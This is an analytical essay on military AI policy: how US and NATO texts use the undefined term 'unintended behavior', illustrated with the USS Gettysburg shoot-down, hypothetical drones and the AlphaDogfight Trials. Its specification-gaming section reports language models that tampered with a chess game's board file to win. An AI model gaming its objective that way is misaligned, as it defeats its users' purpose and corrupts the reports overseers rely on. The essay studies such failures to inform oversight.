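The directive was in force when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, local time. American aircraft had just attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who had responded with drones and missiles. The Navy published a heavily redacted report on its investigation a year later. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, the cruiser's crew mistook jets that were about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship cruise missiles.

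The ship fired two surface-to-air missiles within about a minute. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second missile turned toward another Super Hornet, whose pilot lit the afterburners to get away. The missile passed one to two plane lengths behind the jet and went into the sea, and the crew landed safely. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

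The first shot was clearly an unintended engagement. The second was too, because the Navy used force against a friendly aircraft, although it would not have counted under the directive's 2012 wording, since it caused no damage. The third jet was only selected as a target, which is not yet a use of force, so that failure stopped short of an unintended engagement. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) describes only the second aircraft as a "near miss", but the third is also relevant to preventing future accidents.

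Unlike Patriot's classification software, some of the Gettysburg's equipment did not work as designed. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening and had performed badly for weeks. The IFF system had several intermittent faults, including displays showing out-of-date information. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead had radar problems. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was not working. Navy officials later said that the IFF software problem was not confined to cruisers.

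The investigators still put most of the blame on people. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that the crew had relied too much on information from the ship's technology. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets it fired at were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

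Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that sailors elsewhere in the group had enough information and time to prevent the shoot-down. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report, long after the second missile was launched.

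"Failure" clearly applies here, through malfunctions, software errors, degraded communications and human error. The hardest question is how much the faulty equipment mattered. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that a ship with such deficiencies might misidentify aircraft. The shots might well have been prevented if the IFF system had worked, or if the captain had known that it was broken. The crew could not compensate for the failure because they did not perceive it. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

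### Is the definition too broad?

A definition that includes human error and surprise can seem to make every bad outcome a failure. If so, it explains very little to say that an unintended engagement resulted from a failure. It may also blur responsibility, because the manufacturer can blame the crew and the crew can blame the machine, and the same word covers both. After the Gettysburg incident, "the system failed" would have been true, but it would not have told the Navy whether to repair the software, retrain the crews or replace the captain. (It did all three.)

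Nearly all unintended engagements are failures, so the objection that the word "failure" does little to distinguish one from another is largely right, if slightly exaggerated. Some bad outcomes are not failures, though. When a munition kills a farmer in his truck under a careless order to attack "any vehicle in the box", the weapon has performed as designed and as its commander intended.

A broad definition is still useful for prevention, which is the directive's main purpose. Designers and testers have to act before they know what will go wrong, and the definition determines how widely they look for problems. Under a definition limited to malfunctions, the Army could have checked every circuit in its Patriot batteries and left the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training unchanged. A narrow definition would also give program offices a reason to record accidents as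 "operator error" and leave the weapon as it was, even if its display had made the error more likely.

Both incidents led to broad remedies. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft's IFF be checked with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. TWZ reports that the US Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on the Gettysburg and many other warships, and started 15 training initiatives.

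The definition is much less useful for deciding which weapon to stop, because the directive counts both a crew's misreading and a software fault as failures. If one crew misreads a display that other crews understand, there is little reason to switch off identical weapons elsewhere. But if many ships share a software fault, switching off the system on one ship leaves the others exposed to it. Whoever decides must either find out which kind of failure occurred or stop the weapon before knowing.

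## What counts as unintended behavior

The phrase "unintended behavior" came into American military policy in October 2019 through the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts, many from technology companies, that advises the Secretary of Defense. The Department of Defense adopted a version of the board's text in 2020, NATO adopted a similar one in 2021, and the State Department put the phrase into the Political Declaration in 2023. The wording around the phrase changed several times, but none of these documents defines it.

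### The drafting history

| Text | What to detect and avoid | What calls for a response | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Board, draft of October 2019 | Unintended harm or disruption | Unintended escalatory or other behavior | Disengage or deactivate |
| Innovation Board, final text of October 2019 | Unintended harm or disruption | Unintended escalatory or other behavior | Human or automated disengagement or deactivation |
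| Department of Defense, 2020 | Unintended consequences | Unintended behavior | Disengage or deactivate |
| NATO, 2021 | Unintended consequences | Unintended behavior | Steps "such as" disengagement or deactivation |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Unintended consequences | Unintended behavior | Disengage or deactivate |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Unintended consequences | Unintended behavior | A response, "for example" disengaging or deactivating |

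The Innovation Board amended its draft at a public meeting on October 31, 2019. FedScoop reported that members debated what their chairman, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called the "off button concern". Some members thought the draft left too much to chance, according to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019). The board agreed to make clear that either people or automatic functions should be able to deactivate a system, but it did not change the grounds for doing so.

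The word "escalatory" did not limit the phrase, because "or other" covered every other kind of behavior, but it gave an example of what worried the board. The commentary in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives another, a "flash crash" in which opposing AI systems react to each other and events run out of control. A footnote there explains why the board framed the principle as it did. Armed forces already use weapons that nobody can switch off or call back after a certain point, so a stricter rule for AI might constrain the department. But the board also thought it was "not unreasonable" to worry about systems that learn to disobey commands. The footnote explains the board's caution about off switches, but not why it chose the word "unintended".

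The department made three relevant changes, which appear in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*:

- It replaced "harm or disruption" with "consequences". The board had already used "harm" broadly, to include damage to the department's own communications and decision-making, but a consequence need not be harmful at all.
- It deleted "human or automated". This matters less than it might seem, because an automatic cut-off alone would have satisfied the board's "or" as well. The adopted sentence simply no longer mentions people. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* nevertheless interpreted it as requiring that human operators be able to stop a system.
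- It deleted "escalatory or other". The scope stayed the same, but the only example was gone.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), attributed most of the differences from the board's text to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department. He said the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The article gives no specific reason for any of these three changes.

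NATO turned disengagement and deactivation into examples of the steps people might take. It also added "appropriate human-machine interaction". Because it left out the word "deployed", its version can apply to a system still in testing. The American principle covers how the department designs AI to fulfill its intended functions, while NATO's also covers whether people use it according to those functions. NATO based its principles on "Allied approaches" and work in international forums, but its published text does not explain these differences.

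The February 2023 Declaration returned almost verbatim to the American wording, as the text in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* shows. A second sentence called for other safeguards against "serious failures". In November, the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* merged the two sentences. It gives the ability to respond to unintended behavior as one example of a safeguard against failures, and switching the system off as one example of a response. The revision therefore loosened the link between unintended behavior and deactivation. It also deleted "serious", which widened the range of failures that states should guard against. The Declaration does not explain the rewording.

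Neither the appendix of definitions in the Innovation Board's commentary nor the glossary of Directive 3000.09 defines "unintended behavior". The Declaration defines "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" but not this term. JAIC's *A Closer Look*, which introduced the principles to the public, repeats the governable principle without explaining it. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war* (2020), Shanahan explained the principle by saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems. Michael McQuade, a member of the Innovation Board, came closest to a definition with "behavior that was not the intended behavior", which is circular.

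### Four meanings of "intended"

Behavior can be unintended only in relation to somebody's intention. At least four things could serve as the standard: the written requirement, the designer's purpose, the behavior seen in testing, and the purpose of the commander who deploys the system.

Suppose an army uses an armed drone to patrol a disputed border. The drone chooses its own route but can fire only at targets that an operator selects. Its specification requires it to stay at least two kilometers inside its own country but doesn't limit how long it may remain in one place. Its designers programmed it to linger wherever its sensors detect unusual movement. In testing, it never lingered for more than ten minutes. The commander has sent it to look for infiltrators, but ceasefire talks are under way, and she wants to avoid anything that could look like preparation for an attack. One night the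 drone, three kilometers inside its own country, circles for fifty minutes opposite a foreign army post because soldiers there are unloading trucks.

The drone has met every written requirement, so by that standard its behavior is not unintended. Written requirements are attractive because anyone can check a flight log against them. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* quotes Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the Innovation Board, who described a similar check, a separate processor that stops software from doing what it is "never supposed to do". But such checks work only for limits that somebody wrote down, and nobody wrote one for loitering. Requirements can also be badly chosen, as in 2003, when Patriot software followed its criteria exactly and classified a British Tornado as a missile.

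Judged by the designers' purpose, the drone's behavior is also intended, since they wanted it to linger where there was movement. It would be unintended if the drone were circling because its software kept counting one parked truck as new movement, even though the drone would still meet the specification. Danny Hillis, another board member, was concerned about this kind of problem. He told the board's meeting that AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules" and can get out of step with "the intent and goals of the designer". The designers' purpose can be hard to use as a test because a drone may have hundreds of designers at several companies. Their purposes may differ, and the crew may never learn what they were.

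If the standard is what people saw in testing, the behavior is unintended, because fifty minutes is five times longer than anything on record. A crew can apply this standard easily, since it knows the drone from training. The Department of Defense also requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions. But test results, though good evidence of what people intended, don't define it. Testers may see a fault and put up with it because a repair would cost too much, and the fault is still unintended.

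The behavior is also unintended when judged by the commander's purpose, because a drone circling opposite an army post could disrupt the talks. This standard is closest to the definition of an unintended engagement, which depends on what commanders or operators intended. The same flight could therefore be intended on Monday and unintended on Tuesday, when the talks begin. Engineers cannot build that change into the software years in advance, though they can give the crew a way to call the drone back.

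Small changes to the facts separate the four standards further. "Yes" in the table means that the behavior is unintended.

| What the drone does | Written requirement | Designer's purpose | Seen in testing | Commander's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for fifty minutes because soldiers are moving; the commander wants to avoid alarm | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Circles for fifty minutes because it keeps counting one parked truck as new movement; the commander wants to avoid alarm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
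| Circles for fifty minutes because soldiers are moving; the commander wants them to see the drone | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drifts to 1.5 kilometers from the border in strong wind, as it did in testing; the commander does not mind | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The official wording helps somewhat in choosing between the standards. The governable principle refers to "intended functions" earlier in the same sentence, so "unintended behavior" most naturally means behavior that departs from those functions. That favors the requirement or the designer's purpose as the standard, because people normally assign a system its functions when they design it. But the principle concerns "deployed" systems, and a deployed system also has a function in a particular operation. The directive's definition of failure distinguishes performing "as intended" from performing "as designed", which suggests that design is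 not the only source of intention.

The most workable reading is that behavior is unintended if it either breaches a written requirement or conflicts with the commander's purpose in using the system. The commander's purpose covers loitering that no specification anticipated, and the written requirement covers the drone that drifts too close to the border, even if the commander does not mind. The directive supports including written requirements because it requires combatant commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification, so a commander's indifference does not cancel a design limit. This reading would count some harmless departures as unintended, but considering only the specification or only the mission would miss problems that the other catches.

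### Behavior, consequences and engagements

The governable principle treats unintended behavior, meaning what a system does, differently from unintended consequences, meaning what happens as a result. It calls for the ability to "detect and avoid" unintended consequences and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior.

Unintended behavior and unintended consequences can occur separately. If the border drone flies exactly the route its commander planned, and the neighboring army mistakes it for the start of an attack and sends troops forward, intended behavior has had an unintended consequence. If the drone instead circles an empty valley for an hour because of a software fault, and nobody notices, the behavior is unintended but has almost no consequences. Read literally, the clause on disengaging and deactivating applies only to the drone over the valley.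 That seems backward, since the planned flight is far more dangerous. The clause on consequences partly covers the planned flight, because calling the drone back is one way to avoid an escalation. The board's original wording would have made that case easier to recognize, although "escalatory" described behavior, not its results.

It is also unclear whether the department or the AI must have these abilities. The department's sentence refers to designing AI capabilities "while possessing" them, which could describe either. The February 2023 Declaration was more definite and called for AI capabilities designed so that "they possess" the abilities. Taken literally, this wording would require the drone's software to detect its own unintended consequences, including alarm in a foreign headquarters that its sensors cannot observe. The November version avoids the problem by calling for safeguards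 without specifying where they must be.

An unintended engagement, by contrast, requires the use of force, so nothing the drone has done so far counts as one. Unintended behavior is therefore the more useful term for prevention, because it can apply before a weapon uses force.

An unintended engagement can also result from behavior that was intended by all four standards. Suppose a loitering munition finds an enemy radar inside its assigned box and destroys it, as the specification, the designers, the tests and the commander's orders would all lead one to expect. A family is sheltering behind the radar, hidden from the crew and the sensors, and the explosion kills more civilians than the rules of engagement allow. The unacceptable collateral damage makes this an unintended engagement. The munition still behaved as intended, unless behavior is defined by its results, in which case the principle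 would not need separate clauses on behavior and consequences.

Directive 3000.09 uses a version of the phrase in one place besides its reproduction of the AI principles. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors" that people observe or later discover. The remedy is a software correction, so the phrase covers defects found in the records weeks after a mission as well as emergencies in flight. Elsewhere the directive calls for testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". It does not explain how "unanticipated" differs from "unintended", but a fault that testers already know about is anticipated and still unintended.

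### Whether to define the term

One argument for leaving the term open is that the principles cover very different systems. A definition detailed enough for a drone that patrols a border would be useless for a program that schedules truck repairs. The Innovation Board expected reasonable measures to vary with the system and its use. It also warned that AI systems may "fail in surprising ways". A fixed list of unintended behaviors would omit these surprises, which are probably when people most need permission to intervene.

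Open wording can also make international agreement easier. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (October 2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, observes that the American approach gives militaries flexibility because it is non-binding. Governments that disagree about what a commander may delegate to a machine can still agree that they should be able to stop one that misbehaves. The record of endorsements is weak evidence for this. The note found that no state had yet publicly endorsed the declaration, whereas dozens had done so a year after it was revised that November. Both versions left "unintended behavior" undefined, so the lack of a definition cannot explain the difference.

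The main argument for defining unintended behavior is that nobody can test a system against an undefined condition. Suppose the army requires its drone to turn for home within one minute of any unintended behavior. Testers would not know when to start timing. They would know if the drone were instead required to turn for home after circling any point for fifteen minutes. The department seems to accept this argument in principle, since the directive orders two department offices to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the AI principles. One of them, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, must also issue guidance on how to define such requirements.

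Enforcement is difficult for a similar reason. After an incident at the border, the manufacturer can point out that the drone met its specification, and the commander that it did not serve the mission's purpose. Both are right by their own standard, and the principle does not specify which applies. Two governments could likewise endorse the Declaration, use incompatible standards and both report that they comply. Critics who want a binding treaty have attacked the Declaration much more broadly, and the note quotes an official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots calling it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". A treaty that used the same undefined phrase would have the same problem, although a court or a meeting of its members might eventually settle the meaning.

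The best compromise is to keep the general term open and require a definition for each system. The drone's developers would list behaviors that always count as unintended, such as approaching within two kilometers of the border. Before each mission, the commander would add temporary ones, such as circling near an army post during the talks. These lists would give testers specific behaviors to measure. Because no one can foresee everything, the crew could still stop the drone for something on neither list. Developers and commanders would have to choose limits carefully, since a drone that must leave after fifteen minutes may lose sight of real infiltrators.

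The department already has guidance that could support this approach. In June 2022 it followed the 2021 memo on responsible AI with a fuller plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. The 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the *Pathway* and uses the *Pathway*'s definition of "robust AI". That requirement applies while the 2023 text is in force, but the pending revision could change or remove it. The *Pathway*'s current status outside weapons is less certain.

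The GAO's survey suggests that guidance of this kind has not reached every program. Shanahan had expected this difficulty. He told reporters in 2020 that creating the principles was "the easy part" and implementing them was the hard part, according to AI.mil's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles*. This principle is even harder to implement because each program office has to decide what "unintended" means before it can write a requirement.

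## Behavior that was unforeseen but within parameters

A weapon can behave in ways its designers, testers and users did not foresee while staying within every limit they set. If all such behavior counted as unintended, a crew would have grounds to deactivate a weapon for using a good new tactic. But if none of it did, the principle on deactivating systems would not apply to a weapon that stayed within its limits, even if it did something its commander would never accept.

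### Foreseen, permitted and endorsed

It helps to separate three sets of behavior:

- F is what designers, testers or users foresaw.
- P is what the parameters permit, meaning the limits on time, area, target type and action, including those in the written requirements.
- I is what the users would endorse, meaning what the commander would approve if someone explained beforehand what the system was about to do and why.

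The explanation has to come beforehand because people tend to approve of a risk once it has turned out well. For F, a behavior counts as foreseen if people expected that general kind of behavior, since nobody foresees every turn a munition makes. The answer can also differ from person to person, since a maneuver that is routine to the engineers may be new to the crew.

Suppose the loitering munition's software learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. The commander has again given it a box, forty minutes and enemy air-defense radars as targets. On one mission it approaches a radar along a dry riverbed, below the radar's line of sight, a type of route it never took in testing. The route was unforeseen, but it is permitted and endorsed, and the commander would like every munition to fly this way.

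On another mission, the munition circles low over a village while it waits for a radar to switch on, using the houses to hide from the enemy. The specification omits a minimum height and any instruction to avoid houses, so the behavior is permitted. The commander would not endorse it, because anyone shooting at the munition would be shooting toward people's homes.

On a third mission, an enemy radar on a truck drives out of the box, and the munition follows and destroys it 300 meters past the edge. The commander would have approved if asked, so the behavior is endorsed but outside the limits. The limit may still protect something she does not know about, such as a neighboring unit's patrol. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits must end it or get further input from the operator, so only people may widen the box.

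The hard cases are behaviors that were within parameters but unforeseen. On the most workable reading, behavior is unintended if it breaches a written requirement or conflicts with the commander's purpose. If the parameters also include the mission's limits, this means that behavior is unintended when it falls outside the parameters or conflicts with that purpose, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The riverbed approach is therefore intended, while the village and the chase are not.

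### "Unanticipated" and "unintended" in the directive

The Department of Defense has separate words for surprises and for departures from intention, and it attaches different duties to them. Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", while engineers must be able to correct "unintended system behaviors". ("Emergent" usually describes behavior that arises when parts of a system interact, without anyone having programmed it.)

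Testers are probably supposed to find out whether a surprise is useful, harmless or a fault. If every surprise counted as unintended behavior, engineers would have to remove them all, and there would be little left to decide in the analysis.

The requirement of "sufficient confidence" that weapons "function as anticipated" probably concerns whether a weapon does its job, such as finding and destroying enemy radars, rather than whether anyone anticipated each step. Weapons must function this way against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, and nobody can predict every move against them. The wording could also support a stricter view, that a weapon falls short whenever it does something nobody anticipated. Scharre noted that the 2012 text required these measures to "ensure" the anticipated performance, and he called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. The softer wording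 leaves somewhat more room for surprises, though they are still undesirable.

Other provisions are more cautious and assume that test results are reliable only for the conditions tested. When engineers change a weapon's software after initial operational testing, testers must identify any new "operating states", each of which may need additional tests "to characterize the system behavior". The services must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

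Under these provisions, surprising behavior is not a fault in itself, but it may be the first sign that conditions have changed. Most unintended behavior discovered after fielding will also be unanticipated, since engineers would probably have corrected it earlier if they had expected it. But unanticipated behavior is not necessarily unintended, so the text best supports investigating a surprise before classifying it as unintended behavior.

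### The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of a simulated air combat competition. The results are dated, since AI has now flown real fighters, but the winner's tactics are still a good test of the three sets.

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. Eight teams, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin, developed software "agents" that each flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. The teams had about eleven months from the kickoff to the final. On the first day of the final the agents fought opponents that the laboratory had written, and on the second they fought each other. The top four went through to a knockout round on the third day:

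| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13 kills to 2 |
| Heron Systems against Aurora Flight Sciences | 17 kills to 2 |
| Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin (final) | 16 kills to 4 |
| Heron Systems against an Air Force F-16 pilot | 5 wins to 0 |

The pilot, known only by his call sign "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) says the trials aimed to earn the respect of fighter pilots, as a step toward teams of people and machines.

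Heron, a small company, had trained its agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually chooses the actions with higher rewards more often. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that the training took about five weeks and billions of simulated dogfights against 102 other agents.

The rules of the simulator help to explain what the agent learned. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the scoring in their account of the Lockheed agent. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone extending from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

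(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

A hit from 500 feet therefore did two and a half times as much damage per second as one from 2,000 feet. The formula had no term for the direction of the attack, so a head-on hit counted as much as a hit from behind. A fight ended when either aircraft had no "health" left, or after 300 seconds. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost.

Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there. Heron's agent instead turned straight toward its opponent, attacked as the two aircraft approached each other and veered off at the last moment, sometimes "within 100 feet of a midair collision", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which had entered a rival agent, called this a difficult maneuver that fighter pilots don't typically use, and said the AI had learned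 it on its own.

Training rules restrict such attacks. According to Aviation Week, pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which excludes nearly head-on shots. The simulator had neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, said that both the AI and the human pilot routinely violated these limits. Banger thought that training had still given him habits that the AI could exploit.

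Some people may have foreseen the tactic. There were already rules against it, so the Center for Public Integrity can't be quite right that it was "unimaginable for human pilots". Some designers probably expected it as well. Lockheed's agent switched between three sets of learned behavior, and two of them learned to attack "from all sides, including head on" because Pope and colleagues gave them no reward for getting behind the opponent. Pope and colleagues wrote this after the contest, so it is only moderate evidence of what they expected beforehand. The tactic may well have been in F for the engineers but not for many of the people watching.

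Whether the behavior was permitted depends on which limits apply. The simulator allowed it, but training rules, which do not bind pilots in war, would have forbidden it.

Whether users would endorse it is harder to answer. Banger said that in combat against a single enemy he "would love to have" an autonomous aircraft take that shot. But the Center for Public Integrity points out that the 500-foot rule is also useful in combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour would cover 500 feet in less than 0.3 seconds. An agent could not have learned to avoid debris in the simulator, since each fight ended as soon as one aircraft ran out of health. A commander might accept the risk from debris for a cheap uncrewed aircraft but not for one with a pilot on board, so whether the maneuver is inside I can depend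 on the mission.

The score is weaker evidence about real air combat. The agents had perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues listed among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a tight turn.

### Air-combat tests since 2020

According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), before these programs the military had used autonomy mainly for predictable parts of flight with known rules, such as keeping jets from hitting the ground. In December 2022, machine-learning agents began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it considered normal when moving from virtual to live flight. The flights were partly meant to reveal such differences.

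In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in nose-to-nose engagements. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

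These fights included head-on approaches, as in 2020, but this time the limits applied. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in a DARPA video who said there were "no violations of the training rules". The software included "safety trips", code that defines the allowed range of flight and helps prevent collisions. The tests are good evidence that engineers can hold a learning-based pilot to rules that an earlier simulator left out. The program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, declined to say how well the agents fought, citing classification.

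Testing has since spread to other aircraft and harder tasks. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced flights of a standard F-16 with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) claims 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live jet in eight X-62A flights, using data from a real sensor instead of simulated target data. If the company's claim is right, the AI flew without one of the advantages the agents had in 2020. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights and that the next step was combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then DARPA's program manager, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in the confusion of a real war and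 how far people can trust it there.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* occurs when software satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. An objective only roughly describes what people want, so a system that searches hard for ways to score well may find one that the objective should have excluded.

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem. An agent rewarded only for winning may almost never win at first, and so may learn nothing. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, for instance for pointing the nose at the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that this technique, called reward shaping, can easily reward behavior that the designers did not intend, or that is "not in the spirit of the game". They trained their own agents on a series of gradually harder tasks, which can make these extra rewards unnecessary.

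*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models were told to win against a strong chess engine and given access to the computer running the game. Some of the models often tampered with the game instead of trying to play better, for instance by overwriting the file that recorded where the pieces stood. Winning on an altered board fits the literal instruction, but nobody who asks for a chess victory means that. The experiment shows that a system can find such a shortcut without anyone suggesting it, though not how often a weapon would do something similar.

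Air combat simulations had a similar gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that DARPA's AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". An agent could therefore have won with a turn that would tear a real F-16 apart. Engineers added structural limits before the live dogfights. Hefron did not say whether any agent had exploited the gap, so this example shows only that specification gaming was possible.

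A maneuver that overstresses the airframe and a clever head-on attack can earn the same score. Both are permitted and can win, and both may be unforeseen. They differ in whether the users would endorse them, which the score does not measure.

### Whether staying in bounds is enough

One position is that anything the weapon does within its set limits is authorized. On this view, a commander who chooses an area, a time limit and a type of target accepts whatever the weapon does within them, much as an officer who assigns a patrol an area accepts that it will choose its own path. An autonomous weapon is meant to operate without approval for each step. Testers and investigators can also use a flight log to check whether the weapon stayed within its limits.

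The X-62A program provides practical support for allowing unforeseen behavior within set limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the design of the safety trips with letting its team update an agent and fly it again within hours. The team could hardly have worked that fast if it had needed to understand every new behavior first. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) describes tests in April of stronger safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users.

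The munition over the village is the main problem for this position. The position's defenders can reply that the commander should have set a minimum height and will do so next time. That would improve the specification, but each gap may have to cause harm once before anyone closes it. The reply is more convincing for a test program, where an unwelcome surprise usually means losing some data. Even so, the X-62A flew with safety pilots who could disengage the AI for reasons no one had written into the code.

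### Whether surprise is a reason to pause

A more cautious view is that surprise alone justifies a pause, because people trust a weapon based on its tests, and the tests did not cover what it is now doing. The weapon may be performing very well, but the test results are not evidence that it is.

This argument is much stronger when the behavior recurs. Suppose testers flew the munition 300 times and never saw it circle low over houses. They can be fairly confident that it does so on fewer than one flight in a hundred under test conditions, because at a rate of one in a hundred there would be only about a 5 percent chance of not seeing it in 300 flights. At that same rate, there is almost a 10 percent chance of seeing it at least once in ten flights, so one occurrence in the first ten missions is not very strange. The chance of seeing it on three of the ten, however, is only about one in 9,000.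 If that happens, the missions almost certainly differ from the tests in some important way, and the test results on other things, such as telling military radars from civilian ones, become less reliable too.

A single surprise is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong, but it can become very strong evidence if it is repeated. The calculation assumes that the flights are independent, and three missions over the same village would not be.

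People who know these systems well take this worry seriously. Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that "understandability and verification" were holding the field back, according to The War Zone. He added that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learning-based agents for flight-critical systems.

But "predictable" can mean several things. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes how consistently a system performs from how well people can anticipate its particular actions. A munition could destroy the right radar 99 times in 100 and take a different route each time. Its performance would be highly predictable, though no one could guess its next turn. Consistent performance matters much more than a foreseeable route in deciding whether to trust a weapon. A surprising route is a reason to worry only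 if it suggests that the performance is about to change.

Pausing after every surprise would also have military disadvantages. An enemy who learned that a weapon paused in unfamiliar situations would create them. Predictable behavior can help an opponent too, as Banger found when his own trained habits worked against him. A pause may also be dangerous in itself, since two fighters closing head-on from 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour have little more than a second before they meet. Supporters can fairly reply that a pause need not come at the worst moment, and that a munition circling over a village can usually wait. But this reply makes surprise a reason to check a behavior, which people can do without calling it unintended. Likewise, when a monitor flags an unfamiliar situation, people have a reason to check the weapon's behavior but need not call it unintended.

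### Whether only the purpose counts

A third position is to judge behavior only by whether it conflicts with what the user is trying to achieve, whether or not it was within limits or surprising. This test gives the right answer for the riverbed, the village and the chess game, and it is close to the definition of an unintended engagement.

Judging a munition's behavior only by the commander's purpose leaves out the limits she accepted on its use. If she wanted enemy radars destroyed, a munition that chased a radar out of its assigned area still served that purpose. But she may have accepted the boundary because headquarters knew about a patrol on the other side, or because testers had never flown the munition over that terrain. Staying inside the boundary is often part of the commander's purpose, and in those cases judging by purpose includes judging by the limits.

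Purpose is also hard to judge quickly. The software contains at best a rough version of the purpose, and an operator may not know how a commander would weigh a destroyed radar against the risk to a village. Success distorts judgments made afterward. If the munition over the village had gone on to destroy an important radar and nobody had been hurt, many people would call the flight path ingenious.

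The table applies all three positions to the examples. "Yes" means that the position gives a reason to stop or question the weapon.

| Behavior | Foreseen, permitted, endorsed | In bounds means authorized | Surprise is a reason to pause | Only the purpose counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches a radar along a riverbed | No, yes, yes | No | Yes | No |
| Circles low over a village | No, yes, no | No | Yes | Yes |
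| Chases a radar out of the box | No, no, yes | Yes | Yes | No |
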